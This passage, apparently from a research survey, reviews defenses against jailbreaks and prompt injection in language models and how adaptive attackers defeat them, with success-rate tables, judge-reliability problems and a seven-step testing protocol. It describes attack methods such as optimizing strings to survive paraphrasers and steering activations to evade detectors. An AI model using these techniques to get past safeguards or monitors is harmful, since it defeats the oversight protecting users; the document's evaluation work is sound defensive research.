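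| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect. Each model then answered harmful requests about as often as it did without the suffix, and Alpaca answered nearly all of them. The attack's success rate on Alpaca dropped slightly because GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request.

Paraphrasing prompts also gave ordinary users worse answers. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by roughly 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the paraphraser answered some questions instead of rewording them.

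The paraphraser is itself a language model that an attacker can target. Jain and colleagues used Llama 2 as the paraphraser and, with access to its weights, found an input that made it return a ten-token attack string unchanged. They expected this to be much harder for an attacker who doesn't know which paraphraser the system uses.

Retokenization is a gentler defense that keeps the text and changes only how the system divides it into tokens. A tokenizer builds tokens by merging shorter pieces, and the defense skips some merges at random, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". Skipping 40% of the merges reduced GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but on Falcon the rate rose from 70% to 78%. Vicuna also answered more harmful requests with no attack added, 11% instead of 6%. Jain and colleagues suggested that this happened because its safety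 training had covered only normally divided text.

### Many rewordings and a vote

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) keeps SmoothLLM's vote but replaces the typing errors with rewrites by a language model. The model can rewrite a prompt in seven ways: correcting the spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing and reformatting. The system can use one of these throughout or let a small trained network, the selector, choose for each prompt.

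They tested it against PAIR and AutoDAN, which refines handwritten jailbreaks by repeatedly varying them and selecting from the results. The table below gives attack success rates on Vicuna, first for prompts made without the defense and then for attacks run against the defended system. The last column measures how well the model follows ordinary instructions.

| Defense | PAIR, static | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN, static | AutoDAN, adaptive | Instructions followed |
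|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 100% | 90% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM with swaps | 46% | 48% | 56% | 56% | 18.7% |
| Spelling correction | 52% | 68% | 50% | 84% | 42.9% |
| Paraphrase | 40% | 64% | 52% | 66% | 40.7% |
| Summary | 28% | 38% | 28% | 46% | 29.1% |
| Trained selector | 20% | 34% | 26% | 42% | 44.2% |

Spelling correction halved PAIR's success rate in the static test, even though PAIR's prompts rarely contain spelling errors. This is probably because the test used only prompts that had just succeeded, so the success rate could only fall. Some of them would have failed on a second try with almost any change. In the adaptive test, spelling correction reduced PAIR's success rate only from 76% to 68%.

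The selector did best overall and had little effect on ordinary users of this model. It was trained on PAIR and GCG attacks and on the same collection of ordinary instructions that the test was drawn from, which probably helped. But it also did well against AutoDAN, which was not part of its training. Attackers who could try prompts on the defended system still succeeded almost half as often as they did without the defense. On Llama 2, the selector reduced PAIR's adaptive success rate from 16% to 2%, but it also reduced the share of instructions followed from 44.7% to 31.1%.

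Ji and colleagues also found that gibberish prompts can carry meaning. They had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts, and 83 of the paraphrases contained a recognizable jailbreak strategy, such as asking for the answer as computer code or in a cheerful tone. Human evaluators saw a response and two paraphrased prompts, and were asked which prompt's original version had produced the response. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But paraphrasing reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 100% to 12%, so restating the strategy in plain words was rarely enough to jailbreak the model.

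### What a rewording preserves

The main argument against these defenses is that a rewording that keeps the meaning of ordinary requests should also keep a semantic jailbreak working, because the jailbreak works through its meaning. If the rewording changes the meaning of ordinary requests, the model will answer the wrong question. Gao and colleagues found the same conflict in image preprocessing.

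Defenders can reply that a jailbreak combines a request the model would refuse with a framing that persuades it to comply. If the rewording drops the framing and keeps the request, the model's training leads it to refuse. Summaries sometimes do this. When Vicuna summarized one of PAIR's prompts for Ji and colleagues, it left out the claim that crime was legal in the story's world, though it kept the fictional character. The table above fits this reply, since summaries stopped far more adaptive attacks than spelling corrections did.

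But the reply works only if the model refuses the bare request, and Alpaca did not. It also fails against many prompt injections. An instruction hidden in an email might tell an assistant to forward some messages, which is a normal task. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that even a perfectly safe model could follow injected instructions, because they look legitimate. Safety training gives the model no reason to refuse such an instruction, however plainly a paraphraser restates it.

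Dropping the framing can also harm ordinary users, because context sometimes makes a request acceptable. For example, a nurse may explain why she needs to know the dose at which a drug becomes dangerous. If a summary leaves out her explanation, the model is more likely to refuse.

### Disrupting the prompt and then repairing it

Lin and colleagues combined SmoothLLM's random changes with semantic smoothing's rewordings:

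1. Make several copies of the prompt and change some characters or words in each at random.
2. Repair each copy with one of the seven kinds of rewriting.
3. Run the model on the repaired copies and take a vote.
4. If most copies get an answer, answer the original prompt. Otherwise, return one of the refusals.

The repair gives the model readable text, and a user whose request is accepted gets an answer to the original question. With a trained selector, Vicuna followed 36.7% of ordinary instructions, compared with 38.1% without the defense and 19.8% with SmoothLLM. The defense is slow, however, and ten copies took 7.7 seconds instead of 0.7. Two copies took 1.6 seconds and worked nearly as well against GCG, the only attack in that comparison.

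The defense reduced GCG's success rate to at most 1% on three open models. It did less well against fluent attacks:

| Model | PAIR, no defense | PAIR, static | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN-Turbo, no defense | AutoDAN-Turbo, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98% | 20% | 22% | 80% | 38% |
| Llama 2 | 12% | 2% | 2% | 31% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32% | 10% | 12% | 60% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 12% | 16% | 64% | 31% |

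These results support the reply that rewording can expose a request, since PAIR's prompts work through their meaning and most of them failed after the repair step. Without that step, random character changes reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna only from 98% to between 72% and 78%, while changes to whole words reduced it to between 50% and 60%. Character changes were more effective against GCG, reducing its success rate to between 3% and 10%, compared with 17% to 26% for word changes. Changing whole words disrupts attacks that work through meaning more than changing characters does, but it also disrupts ordinary requests more.

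Adapting PAIR to the defense barely improved the attack. But PAIR revises its prompts using the system's final answer, and a refusal reveals little about how close the vote was. Lin and colleagues did not test an adaptive version of AutoDAN-Turbo, which was the stronger attack against three of the four models. They also excluded white-box searches such as GCG because the defense is not differentiable. The same reasoning had already failed for SmoothLLM, which white-box attackers overcame with other searches.

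The guarantee in the paper's title doesn't close this gap. Let α be the probability that the model refuses one disturbed copy. The theorem shows that a vote among N copies refuses the prompt with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(log(1/ε) / (2N)).

With ten copies and ε = 0.05, α must be at least 0.89. This threshold follows from majority voting alone, so it doesn't show whether α is that high for a particular attack. To connect α to the strength q of the disturbance, Lin and colleagues write α(q) ≥ α(0) + L · q and call L a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast a function can change, and doesn't ensure that the function rises. Lin and colleagues are therefore assuming that refusals increase at least in proportion to the disturbance. This is the premise that attacks are fragile, and a sturdy jailbreak would violate it.

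### An audit with jailbreaks from the internet

The earlier results on SmoothLLM and erase-and-check come from an audit that Pratap and colleagues published in August 2026. They collected 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord. Most use personas, fictional scenarios or persuasive rewording. The audit has 13,800 records, of which 7,800 come from single prompts given to six open models, either undefended or behind one of five defenses.

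One of the five, self-denoised smoothing, hides 30% of the tokens, asks the model to fill the gaps and takes a vote over seven such copies. The attack success rates were:

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoising | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 11% |
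| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% | 10.7% | 16.0% | 11.5% |

No defense helped consistently, and 11 of the 30 defended results are worse than the same model's result without a defense. As with erase-and-check, some of these differences, such as Gemma 4's five successes behind the perplexity filter, must come from chance or from how the tests were run. Phi-4's increase with SmoothLLM, from 24% to 38%, is larger and would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, but one or two such results are unsurprising among 30 comparisons. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the typing errors made harmful requests harder for a weakly trained model to recognize, and Jain and colleagues suspected something similar of retokenization.

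The perplexity score did not exceed the threshold in any of 3,000 records. This is weaker evidence than 3,000 independent tests would be, because the records cover the same 100 prompts at five thresholds for each of six models, and a prompt that stays below the lowest threshold also stays below the others. But the result is clear for those 100 prompts. Their perplexity was no higher than that of harmless text, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also reject most ordinary prompts. Alon and Kamfonas had already noted that their method fails on jailbreaks written by people.

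Self-denoising had the largest clear benefit, halving the attack success rate on Granite 4.1, but the rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 36%. Pratap and colleagues explain that a model asked to restore a fluent text tends to rebuild the jailbreak, since the visible 70% of a role-play largely determines the rest. On Granite, masking seems to have removed enough of the framing to bring back some refusals, as we would expect from the reply to the argument from meaning.

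Semantic smoothing raised the attack success rate on both vulnerable models, whereas Ji and colleagues had measured large reductions. The choice of prompts may explain part of the difference. On Vicuna, Ji and colleagues started with attacks that had all succeeded, so rewording could only lower the success rate. The public prompts often failed on the undefended models, and rewording could make a failed prompt succeed by phrasing the request in a way safety training had not covered.

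These attacks didn't require any knowledge of the defenses, since the prompts were already in circulation and nobody had optimized them against any of the five. Image defenses mostly failed because informed attackers searched for sturdier versions of the same kind of attack, but here the assumption that attacks break when disturbed failed because the kind of attack had changed. An adaptive attacker could presumably do better.

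The evidence about the defenses comes almost entirely from Granite 4.1 and Phi-4. The other four models had a perfect record without a defense, but they may have seen similar prompts in their safety training, so that record doesn't show how they would respond to new ones. On this set of prompts, though, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of defense.

### Looking inside the model

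Detectors can also read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, which may reveal a harmful request whatever its wording. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four such detectors against a white-box attacker. They added a term for evading the detector to GCG's objective and set each detector to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. The four detectors caught none of the attacks on Vicuna and between 0 and 28% of those on Llama 2. On average, 88% of the attempts on Vicuna and 60% of those on Llama 2 jailbroke the model and escaped detection.

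Three of these detectors measure activations in only one or a few of the model's layers, so an attacker can make those measurements look harmless without having to control the other layers. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a detector that follows a prompt through every layer. At each layer, it ranks harmless and harmful reference prompts by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, and records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. Ordinary prompts stay close to the harmless ones throughout, while jailbreaks tend to start near the harmful ones and move toward the harmless ones in later layers.

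The detector needs no jailbreaks for training, and it did well on several kinds of attack. On four models, it scored a random one of PAIR's fluent jailbreaks as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt 92% to 98% of the time. When set to a 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts, it flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, though its reference collection included examples of such prompts.

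Against an adaptive attacker, the new detector still caught 76% of attacks on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna. But it relies on ranks, which have no usable gradient, so the attacker in this test optimized a stand-in for the detector. The stand-in rewarded activations close to the harmless reference prompts and far from the harmful ones. The four other detectors faced attacks on the quantities they measure, so the comparison favors the new one. Zhang and colleagues also did not try a gradient-free search on the detector's real score, like the one Chen and colleagues used against SmoothLLM.

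Attempts can evade the detector using a simpler stand-in that only pulls the activations toward those of the harmless prompts. When the stand-in made up 90% of the objective on Llama 2, the detector caught only 29% of the attempts, but only 21% of the attempts still jailbroke the model. In every setting tried, at most 19% of attempts both evaded the detector and jailbroke the model. Yu and colleagues had seen a similar conflict between goals with their image detector and thought it was a real obstacle until a better search satisfied both goals.

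## Testing safeguards against attackers who know them

A test of a defense is only as good as the attacker in it. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations attacked twelve published defenses for language models, with far more effort than most defenders put into their own tests. Nasr and colleagues chose defenses based on four different ideas:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add markers, reminders or optimized text to the prompt.
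- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on known kinds of attack.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters, separate models that flag suspicious text.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly can't foresee.

RPO and Circuit Breakers faced jailbreaks, and the other ten faced prompt injections.

The attacks came from four families. Gradient methods, such as GCG, use the model's weights to choose token replacements. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model on the scores of its earlier attempts. Search methods keep a pool of candidate texts and have a language model rewrite some of them. Human attackers write a text and revise it based on how the system responds.

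Access varied with the attack. The gradient method needed the model's weights, and the team used it only against RPO. The search had access to the filters' confidence scores as well as their verdicts. The trained attacker received the methods section of the paper that had proposed the defense, a direct application of Kerckhoffs' principle. The attack budgets were modest by the standards of computer security, with at most 800 queries per case for the search and 32 sessions of five attempts each for the trained attacker.

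Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. PIGuard was the most resistant of the filters, but the search attack still succeeded against it in 71% of cases.

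### What the static scores had measured

Many of these tests used AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which a language model acts as an agent with tools such as email and calendars. The table compares AgentDojo's standard fixed attack with the search. The "tasks" columns give the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search | GPT-5 Mini, tasks |
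|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 0% | 81% | 42% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 0% | 71% | 66% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so any defense tested this way on that model would get a perfect score, including one that did nothing. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, on which the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without a defense.

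The defenses Spotlighting and PIGuard reduced the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to just under 50%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would overcome these defenses too, but they did not test this. PIGuard also reduced Gemini's completion rate on ordinary tasks by almost half.

The human part of the study was a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The search and the contest shared 29 combinations of task, model and defense. The search succeeded on 69% of these and the participants together on 100%, although the participants weren't told which defenses they faced. This comparison favors the humans, because the search ran once per combination while many people tried each one. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The human attackers' advantage therefore came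 largely from their number and variety.

The contest is less useful for ranking defenses. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. A filter that only blocks text can't make an attack more likely to succeed, so the difference probably reflects who submitted which attacks and how often they resubmitted text that had worked.

### What carries over to random changes

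None of the twelve defenses randomly alters its input, so the attack success rates measured against them can't be assumed to hold for SmoothLLM and similar defenses. The attack methods still apply, because search, reinforcement learning and human attackers need only the system's outputs and can attack a defense that has no usable gradient. Randomness makes each score less reliable, so the attacker needs more queries to tell good candidates from lucky ones. Many of the successful injections were also fluent texts that presented the attacker's task as a routine part of the user's task, and a few typing errors would not change their meaning.

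MELON is the safeguard most similar to the defenses in the earlier sections because, like the image detectors, it checks how the system's behavior responds when its input is changed. It runs the model a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model makes any of the same tool calls in both runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know about MELON. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew the design, because the search found injections that affected the two runs differently.

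In a separate study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses against informed attackers, including two based on fragility (paraphrasing and perplexity filtering). The tests used 100 cases and agents built on Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B. The white-box attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defense. Without any defense, plain injections had worked on only 9% of cases with the Llama agent.

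To beat the paraphraser, the researchers optimized one string to steer the agent and a second to make the paraphraser reproduce the first. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues had shown in 2023 that an attacker could make a paraphraser return an attack string, and this test measured how often such an attack succeeds. The attacker had an easier task than most would, because the paraphraser was the same model as the agent and its weights were available.

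### The gap in 2026

Tests published in 2026 confirm that adaptive attackers do better, but the gap is difficult to measure. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, adaptive attacks succeeded nearly twice as often as static ones on Qwen3-4B. On Llama 3.1 8B, their success rate was 11.5 percentage points higher than that of static attacks. The static tests used 420 cases, while the adaptive tests used 40 cases selected for being vulnerable, to save computation. Part of the increase may therefore come from the choice of cases.

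Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), tested attacking language models in 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded 0 to 1% of the time on their first turn. Against the same models in the same scenarios, these attackers succeeded 8.3% to 19.0% of the time when they had 15 rounds and could see the earlier responses. But an attacker with a 1% chance on each of 15 independent tries would succeed 14% of the time without learning anything, so repetition alone could explain much of this increase.

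In an OpenAI experiment reported in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an attacking model had a fixed number of queries to a defended model, which it could use for independent attempts or for refining one attack step by step. Refinement succeeded more often for the same number of queries, and its advantage grew as that number increased. Attackers therefore learn from the defended model's responses, and a test that only repeats independent attempts underestimates them.

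The attacker's ability matters as well, because a model can appear perfectly robust when tested only against weaker attackers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, 16 copies of an attacking model shared notes and their best candidate attacks. With 150 queries in total, three weaker Gemini models found no successful attack on Gemini 4 Argon in any of 100 scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, it succeeded in 13.

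Different attackers also find different weaknesses. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one did alone. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against the defended models Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and 7% against GPT.

### No limit on the change and no reliable search

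Image classifiers are comparatively easy to test because the attacker's change has a conventional limit, and searches such as PGD usually find an attack within that limit if one exists. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models have neither such a limit nor such a search.

Any prompt could be an attack, so researchers rarely limit how far an attacker may depart from some original text. This makes defenses hard to compare and leaves the fragility argument incomplete, because the claim that every attack within a budget breaks has no clear meaning until someone sets the budget. For text, the tester has to choose one, such as a suffix of at most 20 tokens or 500 queries with any wording. Robustness within the first budget is weak evidence of robustness within the second.

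The lack of a limit also weakens one of the warning signs from 2018, which was that an attack fails even when it may change the image without limit. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that attacks on language models often fail, even without a limit, unless people put considerable work into them. A tester can no longer tell from such a failure whether the model is robust or the search is weak.

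Gradient searches are especially unreliable for text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG, a gradient search, with a version that proposed token replacements at random. On part of AgentDojo, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and GCG about 25%, so the gradient added nothing. In the full test on Qwen3-4B, a search that used GPT-5 to write fluent injections and had access only to the target's responses succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for GCG. It also used less than half as much computing time per run as GCG when attacking one task at a time.

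These results change what counts as a convincing test. The failure of a well-designed gradient attack was meaningful evidence that an image defense was robust, but the failure of GCG is only weak evidence for a language model defense, even if the attacker has adapted GCG to that defense.

In early 2025, Rando et al. and Schwinn et al. both wrote that human attackers still outperformed automatic ones, but that is no longer true everywhere. Wallace et al. took scenarios from a public contest and replaced the human attacks with new ones written by their trained attacker, GPT-Red. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded far more often than the human contestants had. Wallace et al. caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

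Outside researchers can't easily use such attackers, because developers rarely release them for fear of misuse. The agent-swarm study found only one adaptive attacker that others could reproduce, and it broke 2 of 80 scenarios. The study's own method broke 6 with 25 queries, even though it used an open model as the attacker in this test. Even a careful defender who relies on public tools may therefore overestimate how well a defense works.

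### Judging whether an attack worked

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but judging a jailbreak requires deciding whether the answer is harmful, and researchers usually leave this to another language model. Rando and colleagues describe three problems with such judges. Many count every response that isn't a refusal as harmful. An attack may fool the judge as well as the target. And if a defense uses a filter that resembles the judge, it will block the responses the judge would have counted as harmful, while harmful responses that both miss won't appear in the results.

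A judge that labels failed attacks as successful can greatly inflate the measured success rate. In Hofer and colleagues' study, the judge flagged every successful injection, but only 52.3% of the attacks it flagged on Qwen3-4B and 29.4% on GPT-5 had actually worked. Its overall accuracy on GPT-5 was still 85.9%, because most attacks failed and it labeled most of the failures correctly. Counting the attacks it flagged would have overstated the success rate on GPT-5 more than threefold. Hofer and colleagues instead measured success by checking whether the agent had carried out the attacker's action, and used the judge only to guide the search for attacks. An inaccurate judge still does harm in that role, because it directs the search toward attacks that don't work.

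Attackers that learn from a score can also exploit its flaws. Nasr and colleagues trained one attacker to make a model output a particular phrase. The attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised its score because language models tend to continue repetitions, but this revealed nothing about the defense. The team therefore checked all its successful attacks by hand.

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that inserts punctuation marks at selected points in a prompt to break jailbreaks. To check how well models could judge responses, the researchers had five people rate 1,104 responses from 0 to 10 for how fully each one answered the request, then compared the ratings of 15 open models with the human ratings. The best model was off by 1.42 points on average. The human raters agreed only moderately with one another, so no judge could have matched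 all of them.

Reš and colleagues used the same judge to develop and evaluate the defense. An automatic search chose the punctuation rule that gave jailbreak responses the lowest scores from this judge. The search may have found changes that exploit the judge's errors as well as changes that make the answers less harmful. A second judge, or human ratings of the defended responses, would help separate these two effects.

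An attack's success is easiest to judge when the attacker wants something definite. Zhan and colleagues note that this makes prompt injection easier to measure than jailbreaks, since an agent either sends the money or doesn't. A definite goal can also make a defense easier to build. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations against an attacking model that tried to extract secrets, adapting over hundreds of rounds. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it, and it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This kind of filter can recognize a known secret, but there is no comparable test in code for harmful advice in general.

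### A protocol for defenses that rely on fragility

The failures described so far suggest seven steps for testing a defense that disturbs its input.

1. State the premise so that a test could refute it. It should name the disturbance, the attacks that must break under it, the limits on the attacker and the ordinary inputs that must survive. SmoothLLM's assumption that suffixes are k-unstable, as Kumarappan and Mehrotra state it, is precise enough to test. It clearly doesn't cover jailbreaks without a suffix, such as those in the audit by Pratap and colleagues.

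2. Measure the premise on several kinds of attack, using single disturbed copies before adding a vote. The test should include fluent jailbreaks and attacks written by people, and run the same attacks on the undefended model. It should also report how much individual attacks differ, because an average can hide a few sturdy ones. A test of feature squeezing on only one family of attacks could have missed its weakness against the single-step method.

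3. Optimize the attack through the whole defended system. If part of the defense has no usable gradient, a stand-in can supply one, but the scores of candidate attacks should come from the real defense. This step would have exposed the weaknesses of Guo and colleagues' random crops and of SmoothLLM.

4. Average over the defense's randomness, drawing fresh random changes throughout the search. This step would have caught the error in Xie and colleagues' test of random resizing and padding.

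5. Attack without gradients, and have people attack as well. Croce and colleagues needed only predicted labels to expose an image defense that added nothing to its classifier. The adaptive test of the disrupt-and-repair defense by Lin and colleagues used only PAIR. Searches that score the fraction of copies that comply, and people writing their own jailbreaks, would make a much harder test.

6. Check the judge and the attacks. People should read a sample of the responses, including those that the judge called harmless. A separate program should confirm that each attack stays within its limits. The first check would have caught the confused replies that SmoothLLM's judge counted as jailbreaks, and the second would have caught the faulty attack on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's image classifier.

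7. Report success at several budgets, together with the harm to ordinary use. The swarm attack on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded more than twice as often with 320 queries as with 150, so the lower budget alone would have hidden most of the risk. Reporting the harm properly would have made it clear that SmoothLLM's swaps reduced Llama 2 to guessing on one science test.

The fourth step needs more samples than testers often use. Suppose a defense takes a vote among ten copies and answers a harmful request only if at least six comply. A suffix that works on each copy with probability 0.5 wins the vote 38% of the time, and one that works with probability 0.6 wins 63% of the time, so the search should prefer the second. But an estimate of either probability from ten copies has a standard error of about 0.16, which is larger than the 0.1 difference between them. With 200 copies, the error falls to about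 0.035. An attack that scores each candidate on ten copies will often discard the better suffix, and the defender may mistake the attack's weakness for robustness.

The seventh step requires care about what the success rate counts. In the contest that later supplied OpenAI's scenarios, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the attempts were spread evenly over the models, even 0.5% would mean about 100 successful attacks. Against GPT-5, Hofer and colleagues' best attack succeeded in 4.7% of trials, but it worked at least once on 30% of the tasks when they ran the search four times.

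Small tests add further uncertainty. If an attack fails on all 50 independent requests, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. This limit applies only to the attack tested, and a better attack could exceed it.

The tests of AlcaTRAz show which steps defenders still tend to leave out. Reš and colleagues tested 22 kinds of jailbreak on 33 models, checked their judge and measured how much the defense worsened ordinary answers, whose average score fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. The most common score for responses to jailbreaks fell from 10, full compliance, to 2. But they fixed all the attacks in advance, and they acknowledge that they did not consider adaptive attackers. The third step would be unusually easy here because the rule involves no randomness, so an attacker who knows it can work out exactly what text the model will receive.

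Passing all seven steps would not prove that a defense is secure because, as Nasr and colleagues put it, an empirical test can only fail to show that the defense is broken. Passing is stronger evidence if the testers wanted to break the defense and had the means to do so. Nasr and colleagues advise academic defenders to spend time attacking their own work by hand and to release it in a form that is easy for others to attack.

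### How governments and developers test safeguards

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks developers to start instead with what a safeguard must prevent and whom it must stop. Developers then describe their safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments and decide whether the whole case is sufficient. The seven steps above would fit into the evidence-gathering stage. AISI also asks for outside experts to gather or review the evidence, and for repeated tests as new jailbreaks appear, which a single research paper can't provide.

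AISI accepts several kinds of evidence, including attacks by experts, automatic attacks and static tests on existing datasets. For a defense based on fragility, static tests can support only the first premise, that known attacks break, and not the third, that an informed attacker will fail to find an attack that survives. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) builds on AISI's five stages and addresses how to turn the results of such attacks into an estimate of real-world risk, which the protocol leaves open.

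OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2026 studies follow much of the protocol. Both use attackers that adapt to the target and show how success changes with the number of attempts. But the third step calls for attacks on the complete system, and both studies test the model with the surrounding protections switched off. Wallace and colleagues say that this inflates the success rates above what real attackers would achieve. It also means that the results show little about the protections themselves, including any filters.

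OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 depend heavily on the test. The model resisted all the human attacks recorded in the earlier contest, and new attacks by GPT-Red in the same scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time. On sets of GPT-Red's strongest attacks and on kinds of task kept out of training, GPT-5.6's robustness ranged from just over 50% to 89%. All the non-human attacks came from GPT-Red, whose attacks had also helped to train GPT-5.6, so the model may be better prepared for GPT-Red than for other attackers. Attacks from independently developed models would be a stronger test, since different attackers tend to find different weaknesses.

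## When raising the attacker's cost counts as protection

A defense that fails against a strong adaptive attack may still force the attacker to spend more time or money. Its developers can then make the weaker claim that robust attacks exist but aren't worth the effort of finding. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as security.

### The strict view

Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. They also see no point in artificially limiting an attacker's computation, for instance to fewer than several thousand rounds of search. Nasr and colleagues take the same position on language models. They wanted to know whether each defense works, not how hard it is to break, and they accept computational difficulty as protection only on the scale of cryptography. A defense that a cluster of graphics processors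 could break in a day would not qualify.

A modern cipher may have 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and a machine that tried a million billion every second would need about 10¹⁶ years to try them all. Ten such machines would still need about 10¹⁵ years. But if one cluster can complete an attack in a day, ten clusters can finish it in less than two and a half hours.

Another argument for the strict view is that a successful attack only puts an upper limit on the effort needed to break a defense. If an attack takes 1,000 hours, a faster one may still exist. Gao and colleagues, for instance, broke stochastic activation pruning with a tenth of the computation that Athalye and colleagues had used on the same defense four years earlier.

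### Who pays, and how often

When Robey and colleagues introduced SmoothLLM, which runs the model on several randomly altered copies of each prompt, they argued for comparing how much computing the attack and the defense need. By default, GCG makes about 256,000 queries to produce a single suffix, whereas SmoothLLM typically makes at most 20 per prompt. They put the difference at five to six orders of magnitude, although 256,000 divided by 20 is 12,800, or about four orders of magnitude. In earlier research on adversarial examples, attacks often took little computing and defenses took a lot, but they argued that with SmoothLLM the attacker has to do most of the computing.

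But GCG needs its 256,000 queries even when the model has no defense, so this comparison doesn't show what SmoothLLM adds. If the attacker scores every candidate on a system that uses ten copies, the same search takes 2.56 million runs of the model. The defense then multiplies the attacker's computation by ten, but it does the same to the defender's computation on every request. GCG also uses unusually many queries for an attack. PAIR's successful attacks on Vicuna took ten queries on average, which is no more than the number of times the defense may run the model on one prompt.

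The attacker can run a search once and reuse the result, while the defender must do extra runs for every prompt, including those from ordinary users. With ten copies of each prompt, nine of the runs are extra. After about 28,000 requests, the defense has used as many extra runs as GCG needs to find a suffix for an undefended model. After about 280,000, it has used as many as the search on the defended system.

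Suppose that an attacker spends F on finding an attack, that each submission costs c and works with probability p, and that the attack succeeds u times before the defender blocks it. On average, each success costs the attacker

F/u + c/p.

An altered image usually fools a classifier about only one picture, so u is small and the attacker must run a new search for each picture. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests, so whoever finds it can use it thousands of times or share it with people who could not have found it themselves.

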